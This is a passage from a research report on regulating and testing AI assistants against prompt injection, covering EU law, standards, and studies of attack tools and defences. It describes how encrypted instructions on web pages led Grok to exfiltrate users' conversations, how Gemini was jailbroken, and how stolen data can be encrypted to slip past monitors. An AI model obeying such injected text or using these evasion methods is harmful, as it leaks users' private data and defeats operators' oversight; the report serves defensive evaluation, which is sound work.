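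The part on testing is closer to what an evaluator needs. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Other clauses cover poisoning, confidentiality, red-teaming, acceptance criteria, and when in a system's life a test is triggered. The clauses correspond to several parts of a testable requirement, such as the threat model and the limit.

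The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than researchers might expect, including tampering with data that the system retrieves while it runs. A document planted in a company's search index could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and the provider should consider the measures for both. The definition of "adversarial example" is narrower because it requires a small perturbation. The phishing pages with cropped logos that Apruzzese and colleagues examined might not qualify, but they would fall under the draft's wider definition of model evasion.

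The CEN-CENELEC draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. It also lets the provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, justified in the technical documentation. The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so it has to be used alongside ordinary security standards. A provider could follow all of it and still lose data through stolen passwords or a malicious software package like the altered versions of LiteLLM.

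### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The CRA covers far more products than the high-risk rules do, because it applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Whether it covers an AI assistant depends largely on where the software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance treats an app installed on a phone as a product, but generally not a web application used only through a browser.

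A remote model can still be part of an installed product. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security company SCHUTZWERK, lists three conditions for remote processing to count as part of a product: it takes place at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. A company's own model serving its own phone app would probably meet all three. A model rented from another company might not meet the third, but the app's manufacturer would still have to assess it as a dependency.

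From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must place these products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions".

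The manufacturer has to judge exploitability case by case. The FAQ suggests looking at whether the product actually runs the vulnerable code, what access the attacker needs, and whether other controls already prevent the attack. Its examples show how much the answer depends on the product's surroundings:

| Product | Flaw | Manufacturer's assessment | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home hub | Attackers can run their own code on it remotely | High risk, because they could control other devices in the home | Immediate patch and advice to users |
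| Wi-Fi router | A software library contains a buffer overflow | Not exploitable, because the router never calls the affected functions | Record the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release |
| Office printer | A debugging interface is still switched on | Very low risk, because the attacker must open the printer and solder wires to it | Record the flaw and advise users |
| Smartphone | An attacker can skip the password check | Not exploitable in practice, because the attacker needs the phone and a laser | None required before sale |

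For an AI assistant, the same factors mean asking whether the model reads text from outsiders, whether an attacker can put text where the model will read it, and whether an approval step stops the harmful action. An evaluator would ask similar questions anyway.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not define "known". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) treats an exploitable vulnerability as known if it appears in a prominent public database, such as the CVE list. A manufacturer may also know of one from a researcher's private report, its own tests or prominent coverage in reliable media. A report does not establish whether the flaw affects a particular product, so the manufacturer has to investigate promptly.

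The European Commission approved its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* notes that the guidance also covers known exploitable vulnerabilities. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that a manufacturer who learns of such a flaw just before release may weigh its severity, exploitability and likely harm against a genuine reason for delaying the fix, such as the chance to fix several flaws at once in a slightly later release. Cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving the flaw in place.

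The ban applies when a product is placed on the market. For downloadable software, that is when the manufacturer first offers the version in the EU. A minor update does not count as a new placement, but a "substantial modification" does, because the law treats the result as a new product. SCHUTZWERK stresses that whether a change is substantial depends on its effect, not the version number. An update that lets an assistant send email for the first time could well be substantial, because injected text could then cause a kind of harm that the original risk assessment did not consider.

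### Is openness to prompt injection a known exploitable vulnerability?

Nobody has found a way to make language models ignore every injected instruction. If this general susceptibility counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) could keep many AI assistants off the EU market.

The legal definition partly supports this reading. MITRE lists the general flaw as a weakness, but the CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses and susceptibilities. The attacks also work under practical conditions, as Reprompt and Miggo's attack on Gemini showed. Manufacturers can hardly claim not to know about such attacks, since the press regularly reports them and developers publish how often the attacks succeed against their systems.

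The opposite reading considers the whole product. A susceptible model may be used in an assistant that reads only a company's locked archive, or in one whose calendar software blocks every harmful action the model requests. Neither product is exploitable in the way the FAQ describes. An attack success rate from a benchmark is also limited evidence that a product is exploitable, because it is measured with simulated tools and may not reflect how the finished product's tools behave.

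The wording of the ban also supports this narrower reading. The ban applies "on the basis of" the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the CRA's first requirement is a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Excluding every product that contains a language model, whatever the model can do, would fit poorly with these risk-based provisions.

The narrower reading is more convincing, but it still places a demanding duty on manufacturers. Miggo showed a working attack that began with a calendar invitation and ended with an event the attacker could read. From then on, Gemini's calendar function had a known, exploitable flaw. If the CRA had already applied, closing that route would have dealt with the flaw, even if the model still followed injected text elsewhere.

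A manufacturer could not leave such a route open just because no one knows how to make the model resist. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, explains that where available measures cannot deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the calendar, that could mean removing the assistant's ability to create events that other people see. Warnings to users are a weak substitute. SCHUTZWERK gives the example that telling customers to use a product only in trusted networks does not replace a login on its controls. Telling users not to let an assistant read messages from strangers would probably not be enough either.

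The hardest case is a product that can't be fixed by blocking a single attack route. Suppose the manufacturer's adaptive test makes the finished assistant take a forbidden action in 1% of cases, each time with different wording. Under the draft guidance, these successful attacks can count as known because the manufacturer found them in its own tests. Whether the manufacturer may still sell the product should depend on the action. Adding an unwanted reminder to a calendar could be an acceptable residual risk, but emailing private files to a stranger could hardly be.

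The CRA's ban on products with known flaws gives manufacturers an incentive to test less, since they will then know of fewer flaws. The law limits this incentive by requiring a risk assessment before sale and regular tests afterwards, and publicly reported flaws also count as known. But the ban does not specify how thoroughly a manufacturer must look for flaws.

No binding official text settles the question. The definitions do not mention language models, and the FAQ's examples of exploitability all concern ordinary hardware and code. However, under a recital of the CRA, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments, so the law clearly covers attacks on learned models. Under Article 12, a high-risk system that meets the CRA's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The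 Commission may publish separate guidance on how the two laws interact. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret them authoritatively, and the ban does not yet apply.

### Duties after the sale

After release, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and in proportion to the risk for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. The FAQ does not require a patch for every flaw. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer could publish a workaround or tell users how to switch off the affected feature. This flexibility matters for prompt injection, because the only available remedy may be to remove a permission or add an approval step.

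The manufacturer must also test the product regularly. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests is not enough, and the manufacturer must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different ones. Replaying a stored set of injections after every update is therefore useful, but to comply the developer must also keep adding attacks to the set. The guidance ties the frequency of testing to the product's risk, but this does not mean that the tests must be adaptive.

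Since 11 September 2026, the CRA has required manufacturers to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities in their products, as well as severe security incidents. "Actively exploited" is a stricter threshold than "exploitable", and *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares it with the US category of "known exploited" vulnerabilities. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency has clarified that a published exploit does not trigger the duty unless somebody has observed attackers using it. The vulnerability Miggo demonstrated had no known victim, so it would not have had to be reported as actively exploited.

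A manufacturer who learns of active exploitation has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send more detail, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The final report is due within 14 days after a fix. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the CRA's other rules apply. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in another company's component, such as a rented model, only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

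The reporting period starts once an initial assessment has established active exploitation with reasonable certainty. That may seldom happen with prompt injection, because an attack like Miggo's gives the victim no sign that anything is wrong. A manufacturer that keeps no record of what its assistant read and did may never learn of such an attack. The number of reports will therefore probably understate how often attackers succeed.

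Liability law is another reason to fix known flaws. Freshfields explains that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it could have prevented by supplying a security update. This applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The firm advises manufacturers to record why they fixed, postponed or accepted each vulnerability.

### ETSI EN 304 223

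ETSI, another European standards body, has already finished a standard that covers AI systems in general. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, contains 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of a model. Its wording separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and the difference matters most in the provisions on threats and testing:

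| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Developers and system operators analyse threats and manage the risks | They review the threat model regularly and include attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| Testing before release | Developers test every model and system as part of a security assessment; operators test again before deployment | They use independent testers with skills relevant to the system |
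| Models from elsewhere | Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | – |
| Updates | The threat analysis covers risks from new settings and configuration options | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again |

Developers and operators must also design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks. This requirement doesn't specify an attacker or a limit, so it has the same defect as a requirement that a filter "resist attacks". The more specific provisions are easier to check. For example, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its functions need, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. Under that provision, Gemini's team would have had to consider whether the assistant needed to create calendar events that outsiders could see.

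The standard is more lenient than the CRA on risks that remain. Operators choose their controls based on cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", but under the CRA guidance neither is sufficient to justify leaving a risk in place. If developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. A company could therefore follow the standard by disclosing that its assistant is vulnerable to a particular injection, and still break the CRA by selling the assistant.

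### NIST's security controls

In the United States, NIST maintains a general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" for AI. Each would select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to one kind of use, such as a language-model assistant or a system of several agents. They would complement NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which does not prescribe controls.

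Many of the controls have blanks that the organisation fills in. Under the penetration testing control, the organisation decides which systems to test and how often, and it can add independent testers or a red team. The vulnerability scanning control requires a new scan when someone reports a vulnerability that may affect the system. Version numbers reveal little about flaws in a learned model, so an AI overlay needs to specify what to run instead of the scan.

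### Who decides, how hard to test and when to test again

| Text | Who decides which attacks count | How strong the tester must be | What happens when a new attack appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Legislators named five items; the provider judges which measures are appropriate | Not specified | The system must stay resilient, but the article sets no procedure |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 | The provider identifies relevant attacks within the Act's classes and those on generative AI | The provider addresses attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria | Life-cycle triggers govern testing; an annex gives guidance on evolving threats |
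| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, though databases, researchers and the press can make a flaw known | Tests must be effective, with no set attacker | The manufacturer reviews its tests, treats the risk and reports active exploitation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators | Independent, skilled testers recommended | They update staff training and should review the threat model |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation, through the controls it selects | The organisation decides | A relevant report triggers a new scan |

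The company that makes or runs the system makes most of these decisions itself. The CRA restricts it most, because once outsiders publish a flaw, the company must investigate whether its own product is affected. Under the ETSI standard, a newly published attack leads first to training and a review of the threat model. The standard recommends repeating the full security test for major updates of the system, so an attack that appears between two updates could go untested for months.

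How strong the tester must be is the least settled point. Apart from the European draft, whose criteria may still change, none of these texts specifies how much the attacker knows or how many attempts the attacker gets. One company could replay 80 stored injections, another could allow 200 adaptive attempts in each of 150 cases, and both could report that they had tested for prompt injection. Anyone relying on a claim of compliance should therefore ask for the threat model, the number of attempts and the success rate behind it.

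## Judging vulnerability to new attacks

A company can follow all of these laws and standards and still have tested its product only against known attacks. When a new attack appears, the value of those tests depends on how it differs from the known ones.

### Three kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | What earlier evidence still shows | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of a known technique | Miggo's instruction to Gemini, rephrased | Adaptive tests that reworded the attack still apply | Run the new text several times |
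| The technique, used against a known weakness | An injection that a filter cannot read because the attacker encrypted it | Measured success rates may no longer hold, but limits on what the agent can do still apply | Check the preconditions, then build an adaptive test around the technique |
| The weakness | A database whose response times reveal other customers' data | Very little, because no test looked for it | Review the design and the assets within reach |

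To decide which case applies, an evaluator can describe how the attack works, for example with McHugh's seven components, leaving out the wording and the attacker's goal. If a stored attack works the same way, only the wording is new. Otherwise, the evaluator looks for the system property that the attack exploits. If the Common Weakness Enumeration or a research taxonomy already describes that property, the attack uses a new technique to exploit a known weakness.

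Catalogue entries are often too broad to settle whether an attack uses a new technique. For example, a single ATLAS technique covers all prompt injection. The evaluator can ask whether the existing defences would stop the new attack for the same reason they stopped the old ones. If not, the evaluator should treat the technique as new.

A published attack can also be new to the evaluator. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes and reports that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them. Many published techniques will therefore be new to a team that relies on such a benchmark.

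### The encrypted-prompt attacks on Grok and Gemini

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack it calls cryptographic context injection. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that the attacker encrypts an instruction and supplies the means to decrypt it. A filter that scans the prompt finds only meaningless characters. The model then decrypts the instruction with its code tool. Because the decrypted text is the output of the model's own program, the model treats it as more trustworthy than text from an unknown source.

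To attack Grok, xAI's chatbot, the attacker puts the encrypted text on a web page. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, the decrypted instruction makes it add private data to a web address and open that address. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that the data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026) found no public case of real exploitation and no CVE entry, so in ATLAS's terms the technique was "demonstrated".

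The same technique worked as a jailbreak against Google's Gemini. The user supplied the encrypted request, and Gemini produced material that its filters normally block, such as instructions for an incendiary weapon. Gemini also encrypted its answer, so an output filter could not read it either.

The attack on Grok exploited an old weakness. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* attributes it to the confusion of instructions with content that makes all prompt injection possible. Parts of the method were also known. Assodigitale notes that the researcher Johann Rehberger has been showing since 2023 how data can leave through a chatbot's code tool. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) had described encoded instructions that lie dormant in a system's memory, and tested them on Grok and Gemini, among other systems.

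Encryption still changes what a defender has to do. A filter can quickly decode a standard encoding such as Base64 and scan the result. To read encrypted text, the filter would have to run the decryption that the attacker describes or check the code tool's output. Blocking every Base64 attack in a stored collection therefore doesn't show that a system can resist this attack. The attack is best treated as a new technique against a known weakness, though someone could fairly call it a new combination of old parts.

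### Which other systems are exposed

An evaluator can learn a good deal about another assistant before anybody attacks it, by listing what the attack needs.

| Precondition | Data theft from Grok | Jailbreak of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the model | Yes, through a web page | Yes, the user enters it |
| The model can run code that decrypts it | Yes | Yes |
| The decrypted text returns to the model unblocked | Yes | Yes, in the successful tests |
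| The model can read private data | Yes | Not needed |
| The code tool can contact outside websites | Yes | Not needed, and not available |
| The action goes ahead without the user's approval | Yes | Not needed |

Rony Utevsky, the Adversa researcher who developed the attack, told The Register that stealing conversations does not work on Gemini because its code tool cannot access outside websites. The same technique therefore led only to forbidden content on Gemini, while it led to stolen conversations on the other product.

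An evaluator assessing a third assistant can answer most of these questions by reading its documentation or asking its developer. If the assistant cannot run code, this form of the attack cannot work. If it can run code but the code cannot reach the internet, this route for stealing data is closed, although others, such as a shared calendar, may be open. If every precondition is present, the evaluator should assume the assistant is vulnerable until a serious attempt at the attack fails. The assumption may be wrong, for example because the model refuses to run the code.

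The preconditions near the bottom of the table also matter for many other techniques. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* mentions an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same week, in which a hidden input made the assistant leak a password. An assistant that can read secrets and send data out without approval is exposed to both attacks and probably to some unpublished ones.

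### Training on one tool's attacks

Developers cannot train a model on techniques that nobody has invented, but they can hope that training on many known attacks will help against others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, the team behind RETA, tested whether an attack tool with a higher success rate provides better training material. They compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, a similar tool. Both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for successful ones. The experiment, published in November, had three stages:

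1. Each tool attacked an undefended model on 560 cases from the AgentDyn benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The team kept every injection that worked.
2. The team retrained the model on those injections in one of two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to repeat what it had done when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the tasks and earned a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
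3. The team attacked the retrained model with three methods that it had not trained on: a static attack and two search programs that could try about 250 injections per case. They reported the success rate of whichever method did best.

The 40 test cases came from AgentDojo. They were not especially hard for an attacker, since static attacks had already broken all of them on the undefended Qwen3-4B. The last column of the table shows a third attack tool, which the team developed.

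| Model | Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Training cases broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training cases broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
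| Llama-3.1-8B | Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer and supplied 7,132 successful injections, compared with 4,282 from RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning, the strongest unseen attack hijacked the model trained on PISmith's injections in 19 cases and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. Training on PISmith's injections gave the worse result in three of the four setups.

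The sample is too small to establish a general pattern. Of the three setups where PISmith did worse, one differed by a single case and another by two. If the tools were equally good, PISmith would still do worse in at least three of four setups about 31% of the time. Even a gap of eight cases out of 40, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the two sets of results were independent. The experiment gives good reason not to judge training material by the tool's success rate alone, but it does not show that a higher success rate makes the material worse.

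Some of the rates are also low because the agent completes few of its user's tasks, which gives it fewer chances to act for an attacker. Imitation training cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to about 16% with either tool's injections.

### Repetition of a few techniques

He and colleagues think that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept applying a few techniques to more and more tasks. Rewarding a tool for each success does little to make it search for another technique once it has one that works. Both tools include incentives for variety, but these are based on differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

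To test their explanation, He and colleagues measured variety in a way that ignores wording. A language model described how each successful injection overrode the user's request. One injection might pretend that the user's task was finished, and another might present the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. The team converted the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looked for a small set of basic strategies, the columns of a matrix D, by minimising

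½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁,

where Γ holds the weights with which the strategies combine. The first term makes the combinations match the descriptions closely. The second, whose strength α sets, makes each description use only a few strategies.

Another language model then rated how fully the strategies in D explained an injection from a different source, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding useful techniques, its growing collection should explain unseen attacks increasingly well. With RL-Hammer, the score for attacks from ChatInject, the static method used in the final test, levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. With PISmith, the score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine measurements.

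PIPETTE's own tool uses the score in its reward. A successful injection with score E gets a bonus of 1 − E, so repeating a familiar strategy brings almost no bonus. The tool's collection eventually explained ChatInject's attacks with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77, and models trained on that collection did best in all four setups.

This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Nobody has checked the scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause. Their tool also worked on 12 cases at each training step, while the others worked on four, so it probably covered more of the 560 cases, which may have helped by itself.

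The complete PIPETTE method adds a new way of retraining. The model learns to check whether the last thing it read contains an instruction, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual words. During training, the software compares how likely each word would be if somebody had told the model to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if they had told it to obey. These are the results for the more successful of the two search programs:

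| Model | No added defence | Competing trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (MetaSecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The models remained about as useful as before. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%. On this model, static attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both PIPETTE and SecOPD, so they did not show that PIPETTE was stronger.

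The search programs adapted only by revising their injections after each attempt. They had no instructions about PIPETTE, and a small model wrote the injections. An attacker who knew about the two checks might write text aimed at passing them, but this experiment did not test that.

### Measuring which techniques a test covers

Evaluators cannot easily compare tools using strategies learned from each tool's own attacks. Damianakis and Psounis instead use their own fixed taxonomy, PIAtlas, which divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques by how the attacker constructs the text. Coverage is the share of these that appear in at least one successful attack. Their tool, AutoPI, uses a language model to write an injection for every sub-technique, then reworks the ones that fail.

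One study compared AutoPI with other tools on 949 AgentDojo cases, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. CtH trains its attacking model on increasingly robust targets, and PIMiner builds up a library of strategies. The success rates are for an equal amount of computation, while the coverage figures come from a longer test.

| Tool | Cases broken | Techniques in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
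| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

CtH broke the most cases, but over 99% of its successful injections relied on a claim of authority. The version of AutoPI that tried every sub-technique broke about half as many cases but revealed far more ways to break the model. It missed only three techniques, including appeals to emotion, and those worked for other tools, so every technique on the list appeared in a successful attack by at least one tool.

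AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches the same list that determines its score. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. With 98 successes from each tool, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead. A language model assigned techniques to the attacks, although it was not told which tool had produced each attack.

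Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R(c) be the share of cases in which a system withstands a determined attacker who may use only techniques of class c. If the tests cover a set S of classes, the evaluator sees the lowest R(c) within S. The lowest R(c) over all classes is either the same or lower.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind example in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique but evidently did not explore it thoroughly. An adaptive test can therefore miss a serious flaw even when the technique that exposes it is well known.

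### Tests with unforeseen attacks

A fixed list cannot contain a technique that nobody has described, but evaluators can simulate a new attack by withholding a known one. They might train a system on five of the six classes, attack it with the sixth, and repeat this until each class has been withheld once. The worst of the six results is a rough guide to how well the system would resist an unfamiliar attack. It is probably too optimistic, because the developers may have known about the withheld class when they designed the defence.

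Earlier research that Damianakis and Psounis summarise is consistent with PIPETTE's findings. Models trained on a wider range of attacker skills withstood unseen jailbreaks better, even with the same number of training examples. Adversarial training protected least against attacks that differed most from those in training. Work on RETA had also found that training on repetitive injections could make a model more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks.

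Training a model to resist attacks from one source can make it more vulnerable to attacks from another. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. A test limited to tool results would have shown only an improvement.

When a system withstands attacks it was not trained on, the result calls for the same caution as any other failed attack. SecAlign was trained on two simple types of attack and, in its developers' tests, withstood stronger ones it had not seen. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, MetaSecAlign.

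### The Good–Turing estimate

The attacks that an evaluator has collected can give a rough idea of how many techniques are missing. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If n successful attacks include N₁ techniques that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next success will use an unseen technique is about

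N₁ / n.

If 12 techniques appear only once in a collection of 200 successful attacks, about 12/200, or 6%, of further successful attacks should use a technique not yet in the collection.

The evaluator can see why by removing each attack in turn and looking for its technique among the other 199. The technique will be missing only if it occurred once in the full set. This happens for 12 of the 200 attacks, so 6% of them would have looked new to someone who had collected all the others.

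The algebra gives the same answer. If technique i accounts for a share pᵢ of successes, the expected value of N₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected share of successes that use techniques missing from the collection is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The two are almost equal when n is large. But with only 12 techniques seen exactly once, chance could easily shift the estimate by three or four percentage points.

The formula assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the collected ones. A tool that repeats itself breaks this assumption and makes the estimate falsely low. If a tool rewords three techniques until it has 200 successes, with each technique occurring dozens of times, N₁ is zero and the estimate is 0%. That fairly predicts what the tool will do next, but it doesn't account for a person who tries a fourth technique.

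CtH's results show how large the error can be. Its 788 successes that could be labelled used 21 techniques. At most, all 21 occurred only once, so the estimate is no higher than 21/788, or 2.7%. Yet successful attacks by other tools on the same model used all 13 of the other techniques on the list.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by pooling attacks from several tools and from people, and by counting near-copies from one run as a single attack. They can also check the estimate by leaving out one source and measuring what share of its attacks use techniques that the remaining sources lack. If that share is much higher than the estimate, the collection is too repetitive to support it.

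The result also depends on what counts as a technique. If every wording counts as a separate technique, all 200 attacks occurred once and the estimate is 100%. Because all 200 are injections, the estimate doesn't cover entirely new weaknesses.

### Deriving attacks from a system's structure

An analyst can look for new weaknesses by starting with the system instead of a collection of attacks. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for databases that use machine learning internally. An ordinary database finds a record through an index, much like the index of a book. In a learned index, a model fitted to the stored keys predicts where each record is.

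Schuster and colleagues developed a framework for identifying vulnerabilities that arise from such a use of machine learning, and applied it to a broad set of systems still under development. It pointed to many possible vulnerabilities. They chose three and built working attacks on prominent examples. Each attack answers a question that an analyst can ask about any learned component:

- **Who can influence what it learns?** By poisoning the data, an attacker made an index's use of memory grow exponentially and crashed it within seconds.
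- **What does it retain?** The learned part of a database leaked information about past queries.
- **What can other people observe?** Users of a shared index could find out how one another's keys were distributed by timing queries for their own keys.

These questions can be answered without a published attack, and the answers can lead directly to a requirement. For example, Schuster and colleagues conclude that some leakage is inherent when several parties share a learned component. If two customers must not learn anything about each other's data, the safest requirement is that they do not share a learned component.

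The same approach could have revealed much of the danger in Grok's design. An analyst who traced every way a stranger's text can reach the model would have had to include the output of its code tool, because the code may process a web page. The analyst could then have asked why that output deserved more trust than the page, even without thinking of encryption.

Such a review identifies suspected vulnerabilities, which someone still has to test. The three working attacks show that the framework can find real vulnerabilities, but not what share of its other suggestions would turn out to be real. The framework also depends on the analyst's knowledge of how the component behaves, and that knowledge is incomplete for a large language model.

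Analysts also become more capable, so a design that has survived years of scrutiny may not survive the next review. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, had come through two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that an AI model working with one researcher then found, in 60 hours, an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The earlier failed attacks were evidence only about the reviewers who had tried them and, like the 3/n bound on repeated failures, did not extend to a better attacker.

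### What to require in the meantime

Some requirements are useful whatever the next attack turns out to be. If an attack succeeds λ times a day, does damage L each time, and goes on for T₁ days before anyone notices and T₂ days until the repair, the total damage is roughly

λ × (T₁ + T₂) × L.

The operator cannot know λ in advance but can set limits on the other terms. For an assistant that reads web pages and runs code, the requirements might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

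| Aim | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | Nothing from a conversation goes to an outside address unless the user has approved the data and the address | Replace the model with a program that tries every route out |
| Notice the attack | The operator logs what the assistant read, which code it ran and which addresses it contacted | Stage an attack and see whether staff can reconstruct it |
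| Repair quickly | Staff can switch off any tool for all users within an hour, without releasing a new model | Practise twice a year |
| Retest | Within 14 days of a report, a tester attacks the repaired system with varied forms of the technique | Inspect the attacks, the number of attempts and the results |

The limit on outgoing data, if enforced by ordinary software, would have stopped the theft from Grok whether the instruction was readable, encoded or encrypted. It would not have stopped the jailbreak of Gemini, because the harmful output went to the user who had asked for it. Designs that separate instructions from data can offer broader guarantees against injection, but they make the system less useful.

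Monitoring also has to allow for concealment. An attacker can inject an instruction for the assistant to encrypt the stolen data before sending it, so a monitor that searches outgoing messages for names and passwords would find nothing. A safer monitor checks which address receives the data and whether the assistant had read untrusted content beforehand.

The team should also retest when attackers improve, even if the product has not changed. A more capable attacking model is as good a reason to repeat the adaptive test as a new filter or tool in the product.

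### How well rapid response works

The encrypted prompts are a discouraging example. Adversa reported the flaw in Grok on 3 June 2026 and tried on 4 and 10 August to coordinate publication. RBC-Ukraine's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026) reports that the attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. It also reports that xAI confirmed receiving the report but gave no date for a fix, whereas according to SecurityWeek the researchers received no response. According to Assodigitale, users had no setting that would protect them.

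If criminals had used the attack successfully ten times a day from the date of the report, they would have stolen 770 conversations in those 77 days. If xAI had cut off the code tool's internet access within two days, they would have stolen 20. Some users would have lost a useful function while the developers worked on a better repair.

The attack's success rate on Gemini had fallen by August, although Adversa could not report the attack because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The researchers did not know whether new filters, a new model or both had caused the drop, and they thought the attack might still work. An outside evaluator cannot count the drop as a repair. If a new model caused it, for example, the next one could undo the improvement.

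A quick response to an attack can also be too narrow. For example, the defences that Google added after Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini left open the calendar route that Miggo later used.

The evidence on how many known attacks an added defence can block is more encouraging. Damianakis and Psounis replayed 351 injections that had succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B, this time with each of three defences around the same model. Only 7.7% succeeded again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defences also lowered the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which might be acceptable for a few days but hardly as a permanent fix.

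Those success rates are lower limits, because nobody adapted the injections to the defences. They show that a team can block most of a known collection of attacks, but they don't show whether it can keep out an attacker who adapts to the defences. The experiment also did not address how long a team would need to install such a defence in a working product.

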